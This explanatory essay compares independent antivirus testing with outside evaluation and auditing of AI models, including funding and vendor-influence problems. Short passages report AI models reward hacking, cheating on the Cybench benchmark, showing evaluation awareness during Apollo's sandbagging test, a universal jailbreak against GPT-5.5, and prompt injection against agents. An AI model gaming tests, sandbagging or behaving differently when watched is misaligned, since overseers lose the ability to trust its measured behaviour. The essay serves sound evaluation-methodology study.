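# What antivirus testing teaches about independent evaluation of AI models

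## How outsiders test security products and AI models

Third-party evaluation is the testing of a product by an organisation that did not develop it. Computer security products have been tested this way for decades. Virus Bulletin, a British testing laboratory, has awarded its VB100 certificate to antivirus products since 1998, according to Emsisoft (2026), which sells antivirus software. Several rival laboratories publish new results every few months. Outside testing of AI models is much newer. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, lists past evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. In both fields, testers usually need money or cooperation from the developers.

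### Testing security software

An endpoint product is security software that runs on a computer and blocks or reports attacks on it. Its developer is called the vendor. Antivirus, the best-known kind, originally scanned files for fragments of known malicious programs (malware). Current products also look up files and web addresses on the vendor's servers and monitor running programs for behaviour typical of an attack. Large organisations tend to buy the successor to antivirus, endpoint detection and response (EDR), which also records activity on each machine so security staff can trace an intruder's steps.

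To test an antivirus product, a laboratory installs it on a clean machine and exposes it to collected malware and harmless files. The laboratory counts a block when the product stops malware, a miss when malware gets through, and a false positive, or false alarm, when the product reports a harmless file as malicious. The test includes harmless files because a product that blocked everything would never miss an attack but would make the computer unusable.

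AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes how the large German laboratory tests antivirus products. The testers record the state of the clean system, then open a website or email carrying malware that the laboratory discovered within the previous 24 hours. The product may stop the attack at any point, for instance by blocking the web address, the download or the malicious program once it runs. Because a product can report an attack without stopping it, the testers monitor the machine throughout and record whether the block was complete, partial or absent. In a second stage, the product scans a reference set of widespread malware from the previous four weeks. The testers then run every file that the scan missed to see whether the product catches it as it runs.

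In March 2026, the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested twenty consumer products against 10,000 malware samples on up-to-date Windows 11 machines for its *Malware Protection Test* (2026). The laboratory used telemetry (data sent back from computers in use) to find recent and common samples, and grouped variants so that no single piece of malware dominated. To get exactly 10,000 samples, it discarded some that every product had caught, starting with the oldest. A product scored a miss if it failed to prevent or reverse all of a sample's changes to the system within a set time. The laboratory then calculated each product's protection rate by adding the percentage of samples blocked to half the percentage for which the product left the decision to the user, though no product did so in this round.

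| Product | Blocked | Missed | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 9,998 | 2 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 9,997 | 3 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft Defender | 9,993 | 7 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 9,959 | 41 | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 9,917 | 83 | 54 | Tested |
| Trend Micro | 9,909 | 91 | 8 | Tested |

F-Secure missed fewer samples than Microsoft but received a lower award because AV-Comparatives also counts false alarms. AV-Comparatives sorts protection rates into four clusters. A product in the top cluster drops from Advanced+ to Advanced if it raises 11 to 20 false alarms, and to Tested, the lowest level, if it raises more than 40. What a test measures matters as much as how it weighs false alarms. Panda's scanner recognised only 56.1% of the samples without an internet connection, but the whole product stopped 99.17% when it was online and could watch programs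 run.

AV-TEST awards up to six points each for protection, performance (how little the product slows the computer) and usability, which covers false alarms. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that 12 of 14 products scored at least 17.5 out of 18 in the spring 2026 round. The laboratory copied more than 1.5 million harmless files onto each machine, and 13 of the products flagged so few that they earned full marks for usability. In the same season, AV-Comparatives counted 23 false alarms for Malwarebytes and 24 for K7, both of which were among those 13. The difference is probably mostly because each laboratory has its own collection of harmless files. AV-Comparatives' *List of AV Testing Labs* warns that a product can do well at one institute and badly in an apparently similar test at another.

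Virus Bulletin certifies products but does not compare them. Its VB100 test covers only the scanner and does not run the samples. To pass, a product must detect at least 75% of the malware and raise false alarms on no more than 0.05% of the clean files. The grade rises to A+ at 99.5% detection. Participation is voluntary and costs money. Virus Bulletin (2025) gives vendors at least ten days' notice of a test and at least a week afterwards to dispute the preliminary results.

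SE Labs, another British laboratory, reports every quarter on products for large companies, small businesses and consumers. Its testers combine targeted attacks with live threats from email and the web, according to their statement on AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026).

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, tests security products in its ATT&CK Evaluations by imitating the methods of known attacker groups. It publishes what each product detected or blocked but does not rank the vendors. Eleven vendors took part in the round it published in December 2025. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that some large vendors, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, had since joined PIVOT, a programme at SE Labs, while MITRE's evaluations faced changes.

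NSS Labs of Austin, Texas, is best known for testing firewalls. The original company, founded in 2007, closed on 15 October 2020 and blamed the pandemic, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Testing Company NSS Labs Ceases Operations* (2020). Its founder, Vikram Phatak, relaunched it in July 2025. That November, it found that the security effectiveness of seven leading firewalls ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%, according to NSS Labs' news page *Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet Given All Clear After Firewall Hiccups*.

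Vendors and testing laboratories both belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008. Its members write guidance on topics such as choosing samples and measuring false positives. They also write a protocol for how testers and vendors should deal with each other. AMTSO does not test products itself.

### Testing AI models

An AI model such as GPT or Claude can write a poem or break into a server, so no single set of samples covers everything it might do. Evaluators use several kinds of test, and each supports a different claim.

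The most familiar way to test AI models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score one model after another. METR uses one to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, counted in the time a human would need, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. To compare models fairly, METR keeps the tasks and scoring the same and uses only a few standard harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its tools, preserves its notes and handles retries.

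Tests for dangerous capabilities assess whether a model could do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon, if somebody tried hard to get it to. A low score means little unless the evaluators tried equally hard, which the field calls elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

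Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

A developer may accept that a model has a dangerous capability and rely on safeguards, such as filters and monitors, to keep users from using it. Evaluators test these safeguards by attacking them. Experts at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that drew forbidden answers across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that automatically reapplied the pattern at each turn of the conversation.

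Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended when it has an opportunity or a motive to do otherwise. Apollo Research, for example, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It put the model in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to delete some of the model's abilities or cancel its release. The model still answered correctly.

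Evaluators have also begun to review a developer's own account of its risks. OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgment of whether the evidence supports a conclusion about risk. An assessor may draw on test results, internal documents and interviews with staff. METR reviews developers' risk assessments and has proposed questions for such work, including two that no benchmark could answer: whether the AI agents a company uses internally could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and whether training may have suppressed the evidence of worse misalignment without removing the misalignment.

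Four organisations do much of this testing. METR mainly tests how much models can do without human help. It takes no payment for its evaluations and reviews, though developers have given it access to models and free tokens. Apollo Research specialises in testing for deception and other signs that a model is working against its developer's intentions. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, tests both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), focuses on capabilities relevant to national security. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department.

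### Products that protect AI systems

Security laboratories now do some AI testing, but it differs from the work of METR or Apollo. Many companies use AI agents, which are models that can read email, edit files or call other software on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions for the agent in a web page or document, which is called prompt injection. Vendors sell products that inspect what goes into and out of the agent and block harmful steps, and the laboratories test those products. In July 2026, for instance, AMTSO's calendar recorded the publication of its *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a test of gateways and firewalls.

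AMTSO (2026) announced in early September that its members had approved guidelines for such tests, and AMTSO's *Documents* gives 2 September as the date of adoption. The June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), excluded the AI model's alignment and resistance to jailbreaks as properties to test in their own right. If the model refuses a malicious instruction by itself, the tester should report the refusal but give the security product no credit for it. A test case normally counts only if the attack succeeds with the product switched off. Someone evaluating the model would be measuring that refusal, but it is of little use to a laboratory testing the product, because the attack has failed before the product had anything to do.

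### Differences between security products and AI models

An outsider can buy most security products and test them without asking anyone. After SE Labs published its results for the third quarter of 2026, AMTSO printed a complaint from TotalAV that SE Labs had tested its product without contacting the company. Outsiders can test a publicly available AI model in the same way, but before release they can test it only if the developer gives them access. METR labels 12 of the 15 evaluation reports on its list as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

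A sample in an antivirus test is usually either malicious or harmless, partly because testers remove ambiguous cases. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* excludes remote administration software, password recovery programs and commercial keyloggers from the false-positive test, since a reasonable product might flag them. AV-Comparatives likewise discarded "grey" sites and files from its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026). The remaining samples suit a two-way count like the one in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 procedures*, where each sample is either a hit or not. There is no agreed test for whether an AI model is "safe". A request for code that exploits a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix the flaw, and the right answer may depend on which. There is not even a settled method for evaluating misalignment, and OpenAI explicitly leaves open how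 outsiders should do it.

An AI model is also a less definite thing to test than an antivirus product. Laboratories test home antivirus products with their default settings, which most buyers keep. A model's capabilities depend on the harness and the budget, and a determined attacker may have a better harness than the evaluator had.

When antivirus software fails, the buyer's files and accounts are usually the first at risk, although criminals also link infected machines into botnets and use them against others. Selinger mentions a botnet of 17 million devices that the Dutch authorities shut down. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, can do its worst damage to people who never bought or used it, such as the victims of an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice.

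An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Apollo's staff saw signs of this awareness when they read GPT-5.5's written reasoning from the sandbagging test.

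## Three positions on how outsiders should test

Developers and testers disagree about how much say a developer should have when an outsider tests its product. Many security vendors, and the largest AI developers, want testers to follow procedures that developers have helped to shape. A group of AI researchers wants developers to have as little control as possible over payment, access and publication. Others put less trust in tests and would rather judge a product by how well it works in use. These camps overlap. CrowdStrike, for example, has criticized benchmarks for failing to predict real-world performance, but one of its employees helped write AMTSO's rules for testing antivirus products.

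### Testing under agreed rules

AMTSO issued general principles for testers in 2008. Many testers adopted them, but AMTSO came to think the principles gave too little structure to improve testing worldwide. In May 2018, AMTSO (2018) announced that a large majority of its members had approved a detailed protocol. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) is a revised version that guides testers and vendors through a test from the first notice to the final check.

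The tester starts by sending its plan to every vendor whose product it might include, or posting it on AMTSO's website. It must give vendors at least five business days' notice, and it must notify those it contacts directly at about the same time so that none has extra time to prepare. A vendor can ask the tester to leave its product out, but the tester does not have to agree unless the test plan offers an opt-out.

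The plan states the types of product and threat, the method, the product versions and settings, and how the tester will score results. It also covers where the samples come from, what evidence vendors will receive, and whether vendors can dispute the results. AMTSO asks that vendors learn enough about the sources to see why the samples are relevant, but not enough to influence the outcome.

Each vendor then decides whether to become a "participant". This costs nothing extra, but the vendor has to sign a statement disclosing anything that might distort the test, such as a feature that treats files differently because their folders have names that testers are known to use. It must also disclose any important difference between the copy under test and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a copy built to do well in tests a "golden sample". In return, a participant may check that the tester has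 configured its product correctly, and may comment on its results on AMTSO's website. A vendor that declines stays in the test but can comment only on its reasons for declining.

While the test runs, vendors may not change their products specifically to affect the result, though ordinary updates can continue. The tester must treat all products equally and may not show the samples to some vendors early. If a product fails bizarrely, say by falling from 90% detection one month to zero the next, the tester must try to contact the vendor instead of simply calling the product defective.

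The published report must disclose who funded the test, any conflicts of interest, how the tester obtained the products and what other services it sells to vendors. Those services matter because AMTSO lets a tester limit previews of results, and the chance to dispute them, to vendors that pay for consultancy. If a tester limits disputes and only some vendors take part, the report must name those vendors. The tester then signs a statement that it followed the protocol. AMTSO checks the documents, normally within two business days of the end of the test, and posts its decision alongside the vendors' comments and the tester's replies.

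AMTSO's approval covers a test's process but not the accuracy of its results. Mark Kennedy of Symantec, a vendor that supported the protocol, admitted in AMTSO's 2018 announcement that it "doesn't require that a test has value". He argued that it gives customers the information to judge a test's value for themselves.

A recent test by the laboratory MRG Effitas shows how the protocol is applied. According to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), the laboratory gave notice on 20 May 2026, began testing on 26 May and published its results on 24 August. Vendors then had until 1 September to comment. Six days' notice would have been too short under the 2019 version, which counts only Monday to Thursday as business days. But AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with the newer version 1.3, which may have a different rule. Of the eight vendors in the test,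 only Avast and Avira became participants. The other six included Microsoft and Symantec, whose employees had helped write the 2019 version. Under that version, a vendor that declines participant status does not have to disclose golden samples or features that distort tests, so these disclosure rules may cover only a minority of the products in a test.

AMTSO justifies the protocol on the premise that testing is "more likely to be transparent and Fair if there is communication" between tester and vendor. A tester may switch off a feature by mistake or fail to notice that a product has lost its connection to the vendor's servers, and the vendor is well placed to spot the error. Buyers who rely on a flawed test may end up with worse protection. AMTSO also warns that bad tests cost vendors money and shift their attention from detecting threats to satisfying testers. These reasons are plausible,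 but AMTSO offers no data showing that tests with notice are more accurate than tests without it.

AMTSO had already taken this position in February 2017, after the vendors Cylance and CrowdStrike publicly criticised independent testers. Sophos' *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017) reproduces its statement. AMTSO called a test unfair if it gave vendors no chance to engage with the tester, comment on the approach or check the configuration. It also supported a tester's right "to test any available product without limitation", as long as the tester followed AMTSO's draft standards. Sophos, itself a vendor, agreed. Its chief technology officer, Joe Levy, urged vendors not to avoid tests and to think twice before threatening laboratories with lawsuits. Simon Reed, who ran its research laboratory, said that even if testers published nothing,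 he would want Sophos in at least half of their tests "purely for an independent quality-control point of view".

Testers also benefit from the arrangement. AMTSO promises to defend a compliant test in public if anyone accuses the tester of improper behaviour, and to argue for testers' access to all anti-malware products. In 2026 its new president, Stefan Dumitrascu, said that AMTSO should be "a catalyst for testers and security vendors working together". Some testers have extended the protocol to products that protect AI systems. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) commits the laboratory to version 1.3 of the protocol and lets vendors review and dispute results before publication.

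The people who wrote these rules had a commercial interest in them. Ten of the fifteen members of the 2019 drafting group worked for vendors and two for testing laboratories. In 2018, AMTSO said its mission was "to improve business conditions" in the development, use, testing and rating of anti-malware products. AMTSO's members elect its board from among themselves, and the four people they elected in 2025 came from two vendors and two testing laboratories (AMTSO, 2025). NSS Labs, a tester that had once had an employee in the drafting group, objected strongly enough to sue AMTSO in 2018.

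AI developers also favour cooperation, but on terms that leave more decisions to them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among the leading AI developers that belong to the Forum. It lists three purposes for outside testing: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own assessment. They may rerun its tests, especially when a model has scored just below the threshold for a dangerous capability. They may instead review the method, asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or they may examine the whole argument from test results to the claim that a model is safe. The Forum acknowledges that a review of the method cannot catch errors in how the developer ran the test. A rerun may also produce a different result because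 a model's answers vary.

In robustness testing, outsiders use their own methods to check whether the developer's conclusions still hold, including by attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in a classified field. The Forum says this work serves more to design specialised tests or add capacity at busy times than to evaluate safety claims. A developer that reports it as independent testing is therefore claiming more for it than the Forum does.

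The Forum argues that developers should decide because their own staff know the systems best and few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure work. There are also no common technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so results from different assessors are hard to compare. The Forum therefore says that developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Under this approach, a developer could keep outsiders away from the model that most needed testing, whereas AMTSO lets a tester go ahead over a vendor's objections.

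In its 2026 post on what makes third-party evaluations valid, OpenAI wants each report to state exactly which claim the test supports. The claim may be that a model can do something when evaluators try hard to draw it out, that one model outperforms another under equal conditions, or that a safeguard withstands a certain kind of attacker. Each claim needs a different harness. A standard harness like METR's suits comparisons, but it may lack a feature that one of the models needs. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work so the model could keep track of a long task.

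OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they checked for effects that could distort a score. Besides reward hacking and sandbagging, it lists refusals, which can hide what a model is able to do; contamination, in which the model has seen the answers in training or finds them online during the test; and broken problems, such as tasks with missing files or wrong answer keys. In Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, for example, the model's correct answers are less reassuring because its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in the comparison samples.

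OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. It also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance out of its models. It asks anyone testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because it thinks users are likely to work through that interface. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its models score, but the advice does not always favour it. Getting better performance out of a model makes it look stronger in a comparison, which helps sales, but also more dangerous in a test of its hacking ability, which may delay its release. OpenAI does not discuss who should pay evaluators or whether a developer may stop them from publishing.

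### Taking control away from developers

Those omissions are central to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing AI companies. His 47 co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research as well as academics and policy researchers, though they do not all endorse every claim.

Their argument starts from a conflict of interest. A developer has to decide whether its model is too risky to release while competing to release it, and managers may press safety staff to approve a launch on time. More openness would only partly help, because some information has to stay secret from attackers or competitors who could use it, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Their solution is for independent experts to examine the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors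 do.

They draw warnings as well as encouragement from other industries. They attribute the catastrophic audit failures at Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts proved fraudulent, to auditors getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a case in which regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders rigorously check whether what a developer says about its safety and security is true, and judge how its systems and practices measure up to relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best, and the proposal mainly concerns models that developers do not release for download.

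Under this definition, testing a model is only part of an audit. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot has good safeguards and still misjudge the company. The company may be using a research model internally with far wider permissions, or it may relax a filter the week after the test. A thief who steals the model can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor examined. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine computing hardware, security and decision-making as well as models.

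One paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are the paper's own, and it describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take great skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment |
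| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the areas sampled; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

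The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, auditors test one system, read a limited set of documents and largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they reproduce some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. At AAL-3, they can examine any system or decision. At AAL-4, they assume the company may try to cheat, so they inspect sites at short notice and test hardware for tampering. The authors suggest that governments may one day need such audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

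Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1, a level at which auditors would not expect to catch a company that was hiding something.

Most of the AI assessments they surveyed, up to December 2025, fell short of AAL-1. Evaluators usually had no more access than an ordinary customer, and only a few saw a model early or could examine more than its outputs. Developers' reports often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluators' names. The tests varied in quality, and developers and evaluators usually didn't publish a detailed account of the threats they were testing for. Most assessments examined a system at only one point in time,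 although developers frequently updated their systems afterwards. They also provided little information about how the company made decisions or whether its staff took safety seriously. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

To make auditors more independent, the authors would require them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The authors also want secure test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests, so that it cannot prepare for later ones. AMTSO's protocol, by contrast,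 relies on vendors knowing the test plan in advance.

The proposal leaves developers some influence. It requires funding from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. At every level, the company can correct factual errors before publication, and the public may see only a summary or a redacted report, while the full version goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. This is much closer to AMTSO's vendor comments and dispute process than the proposal's criticism of current practice might suggest.

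Some of the authors' employers have a commercial interest too. UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, could sell audits, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for insuring businesses that use AI. Demand for audits could bring more work to Apollo Research and other evaluators. There is little direct evidence yet that such audits would prevent harm. The authors point out that government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before release, but the institutes were testing models rather than auditing companies.

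### Trusting results in use

CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* (2026), an August post about AI benchmarks in cybersecurity, argues that even an independent tester with full access can measure the wrong thing. "Benchmaxxing" means improving a model's score on a benchmark without an equal gain in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. CrowdStrike sells endpoint products and is developing AI systems to do the work of security analysts.

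CrowdStrike says the security industry made this mistake in the previous decade with "detection coverage", roughly the share of a set of known attack methods that a product can detect. Vendors passed prepared tests, but passing "was a poor proxy for stopping adaptive adversaries in real environments". A real attacker who fails with one method tries another. CrowdStrike expects AI benchmarks to mislead buyers in the same way, though it bases the historical comparison on experience and cites no study.

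Its objections to the benchmarks themselves are more specific. A benchmark needs known answers for scoring, so it is built from old attacks, while defenders have to deal with new and ambiguous ones. Leaderboards tend to give little weight to cost and speed, and they seldom show how much harm a mistake would do. An overall score can also hide a dangerous weakness. An attacker could get past a system that handles 97% of cases if the remaining 3% formed a connected path through the network. And a developer that repeatedly checks its work against the same public questions gradually adapts to them, even if it never trains the model on the answers.

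Models can also cheat. CrowdStrike cites a July 2026 finding by the security company Dreadnode that more than a third of successful attempts at tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skills, involved cheating. Some models searched for published accounts of the attacks, and others worked out answers from information about the test environment. OpenAI warns of the same problems but thinks evaluators can handle them by checking and reporting more carefully. CrowdStrike considers public benchmarks useful for noticing when an update has made a system worse, but not for predicting how well it will protect a customer.

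CrowdStrike's remedy is largely private evaluation. The company builds detailed replicas of customers' networks, imitates real attackers' methods and regularly changes the test material. It separates the people who design the evaluations from those who build the products, and it measures cost, delay and completeness as well as success. It advises other organisations to run private evaluations too, using their own data and systems. A buyer that does so may well learn more than it would from a leaderboard.

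Outsiders cannot check CrowdStrike's own evaluations, however. The company chooses the attacks, runs the tests and decides which results to publish, and the post gives no results. Keeping two groups of employees apart may stop test questions from leaking, but both groups still work for the vendor. Success in a replica of a customer's network also does not show how many real break-ins the product prevented. Outsiders can inspect CyberSOCEval, an open set of tests based on the work of security analysts, which CrowdStrike published with Meta.

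In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021), Begoli, Bridges and colleagues had proposed a more public way to find out which AI-based security tools work. They wanted the law to require tests modelled on the trials of new vaccines. They worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and had no product to sell, although the US Navy was funding the laboratory to test such tools.

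In the first phase, experts examine a tool's design and run small tests to see whether it could work at all. The Oak Ridge researchers had tried something similar with a few dozen companies and found that "the propensity for salesmanship clouds the merit of the discussion". In the second phase, testers run the tool in a laboratory against malicious and harmless software and try known ways of fooling its AI. The researchers cite earlier contests for the Navy as examples of testing on this scale. Testers exposed antivirus products to 100,000 files in one contest, and in another they launched hundreds of attack campaigns against a simulated network with its own email and imitation users.

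The next phase is a pilot in a real network. Alongside the computers that the tool protects, the network's operator installs honeypots, which are decoy computers with a nearly identical setup but no defences. They serve as the placebo group, so if attackers do much more damage to them, the tool is probably helping. Hired attackers can speed up the comparison. In the last phase, customers use the tool while somebody monitors its performance, so that it can be withdrawn if it proves ineffective or easy to fool, like a vaccine with unexpected side effects.

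This proposal is appealing because passing the laboratory tests only qualifies a tool for a trial in actual use. Begoli and colleagues want government to act as an "honest broker" that sets standards for the tests and judges the results impartially, and they want the public to see the results. They consider MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, which many vendors treat as a major test, only an industry counterpart to the first phase, because the evaluations describe a product's strengths and weaknesses without rigorous testing.

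The comparison with medicine is weakest at the placebo. A vaccine trial assigns people to the two groups at random, and their exposure to the virus doesn't depend on which group they are in. An attacker, however, chooses targets and may well notice that a computer without defences is bait. The Oak Ridge researchers offered the vaccine trial as an inspiration, not an exact model, and had not completed a pilot of this kind when they wrote. They were unsure how to measure a tool's performance across many companies, since network operators dislike sharing data, and they expected long contracts to make recalls difficult.

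### Where the positions conflict

The positions differ most clearly on funding. AMTSO asks testers to disclose who funds them, while Brundage and colleagues would eventually forbid companies from paying for their own audits. Which is right depends partly on whether testers go easier on companies that pay them.

AMTSO's system of advance notice is harmless if vendors use it to correct mistakes, but not if they use it to tune their products to the test. CrowdStrike expects such tuning wherever a public score attracts attention. Testers could respond by publishing results without a score, as MITRE does, or by giving a written opinion, as an auditor would. It is unclear whether buyers and the public could tell from such a result if a product is good enough.

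AMTSO also defends testing without the vendor's consent, but an evaluator who needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased AI model may have to accept conditions on what to publish. Both AMTSO and the would-be AI auditors assume that the results of a well-run test are informative about what happens outside it. Do users of products that do well in tests suffer fewer break-ins, and do models that pass safety evaluations cause less harm?

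## Whether it matters who pays the tester

Whoever pays for a test may be able to influence which products appear in it, what the tester measures, whether the public sees a bad result, and the result itself. People who distrust vendor-funded testing tend to worry that vendors buy good results. Security testers' own accounts of how they earn money show vendors openly influencing the other three, none of which requires the tester to lie.

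### What vendors pay for

Some testers charge vendors to take part, including Virus Bulletin for its VB100 certificate and MITRE for its ATT&CK Evaluations. MITRE (2020) said the 21 vendors in that year's round had paid for the evaluations, but the price is not public. MITRE refused to disclose it when the programme began, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Changes the Game in Security Product Testing*. MITRE Engenuity's later invitation to vendors, *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, gives an email address for enquiries but no price.

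Paying MITRE does not guarantee a vendor a place, because MITRE chooses who takes part, but MITRE cannot make a vendor enter. The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks dropped out before the 2025 round and said they wanted to concentrate on their products. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave further reasons in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He conceded that his team tries to make the test harder every year and had perhaps gone too far. The team had also stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives, which he promised to revive. MITRE invited contributors to help shape the design, objectives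 and metrics of the 2026 round.

Those conversations may improve MITRE's test. But a tester whose paying customers can leave has a reason to design a test they are willing to take, and the vendors that left got to tell MITRE what they thought the next test should contain.

Other laboratories let vendors enter tests for free and sell them other things. AV-Comparatives' *Funding* states that entry to the laboratory's public tests is free, but that vendors can pay for consultancy and feedback afterwards and for the right to use its logos. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* also lists bug reports, lists of samples and details of false alarms among the things vendors can buy, and states that the fee does not influence results. SE Labs' *Public and private testing* explains that the laboratory also funds its comparative tests by selling consultancy to vendors. CrowdStrike has described its appearances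 in both laboratories' public tests as "non-paid". Entry may have been free, but both test series depend on vendors' money.

AV-Comparatives chooses products for its public series according to its capacity, technical limits and demand, so a vendor cannot get in simply by paying. But a vendor can pay to learn exactly which samples its product missed and fix those failures before the next round, while a rival that declined the service has to identify its own failures.

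David Harley, a researcher at the antivirus vendor ESET, described a harsher version of this arrangement in a conference paper, *The (testing) world turned upside down* (Harley, 2017). One tester, which he did not name, made vendors pay to see the full report, to get errors corrected and to obtain the malware their products had supposedly missed. Vendors also had to sign an agreement that largely prevented them from criticising the test in public. Payment could therefore affect the result, since a vendor that refused to pay might be left with a wrongly low score.

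Selling licences to advertise results gives a tester a different incentive. SE Labs sells the right to redistribute its reports, either for a year or permanently. Hardly any vendor will pay to advertise a poor result, so a tester that depends on licences earns more if more products do well. It can achieve this by grading all products generously, without favouring any particular vendor. In AV-TEST's spring 2026 round, most products got full marks or nearly so, which is consistent with either generous grading or a market full of good products.

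### Tests that a vendor commissions

Harley divided tests into three types. In internal testing, a vendor compares its own product with its rivals'. He considered this normal and useful until the marketing department published the results. In commissioned testing, a vendor hires someone else to make the comparison. In independent testing, the tester does not tailor the test to show off one vendor's product. The same laboratory may do both commissioned and independent tests, so a reader has to check which type a particular test was, as well as which laboratory ran it.

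Harley thought that trust in a commissioned test should depend on whether the tester is really independent and competent, and on how much the sponsor controls the method. He saw no reason to assume that commissioned tests are dishonest. A tester can limit the sponsor's control or turn the job down. But sponsors usually get the test they ask for, and they may make the final decision about which results are published and how. Once a sponsor has the results, the tester cannot control how the sponsor uses them in advertisements.

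MRG Effitas, a laboratory that sells tests to vendors, wrote in its 2017 blog post *TestMyAV* that a sponsor can withhold a test it does not win, and that this is the main reason sponsors win every sponsored test that is published. The sponsor also chooses the date, the competitors and the kind of test, so it can wait until a new version of its product is ready, leave out a strong rival and avoid whatever its product does badly. The report can therefore favor the sponsor even if every measurement in it is correct.

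A sponsor who can withhold results can mislead readers even without any other control over the test. Suppose a mediocre product has a one-in-four chance of a flattering result in any one test, and the vendor pays for four independent tests. The chance of at least one flattering result is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. If the vendor publishes only that one, readers will think the product is better than it is, even though the laboratory tested it honestly.

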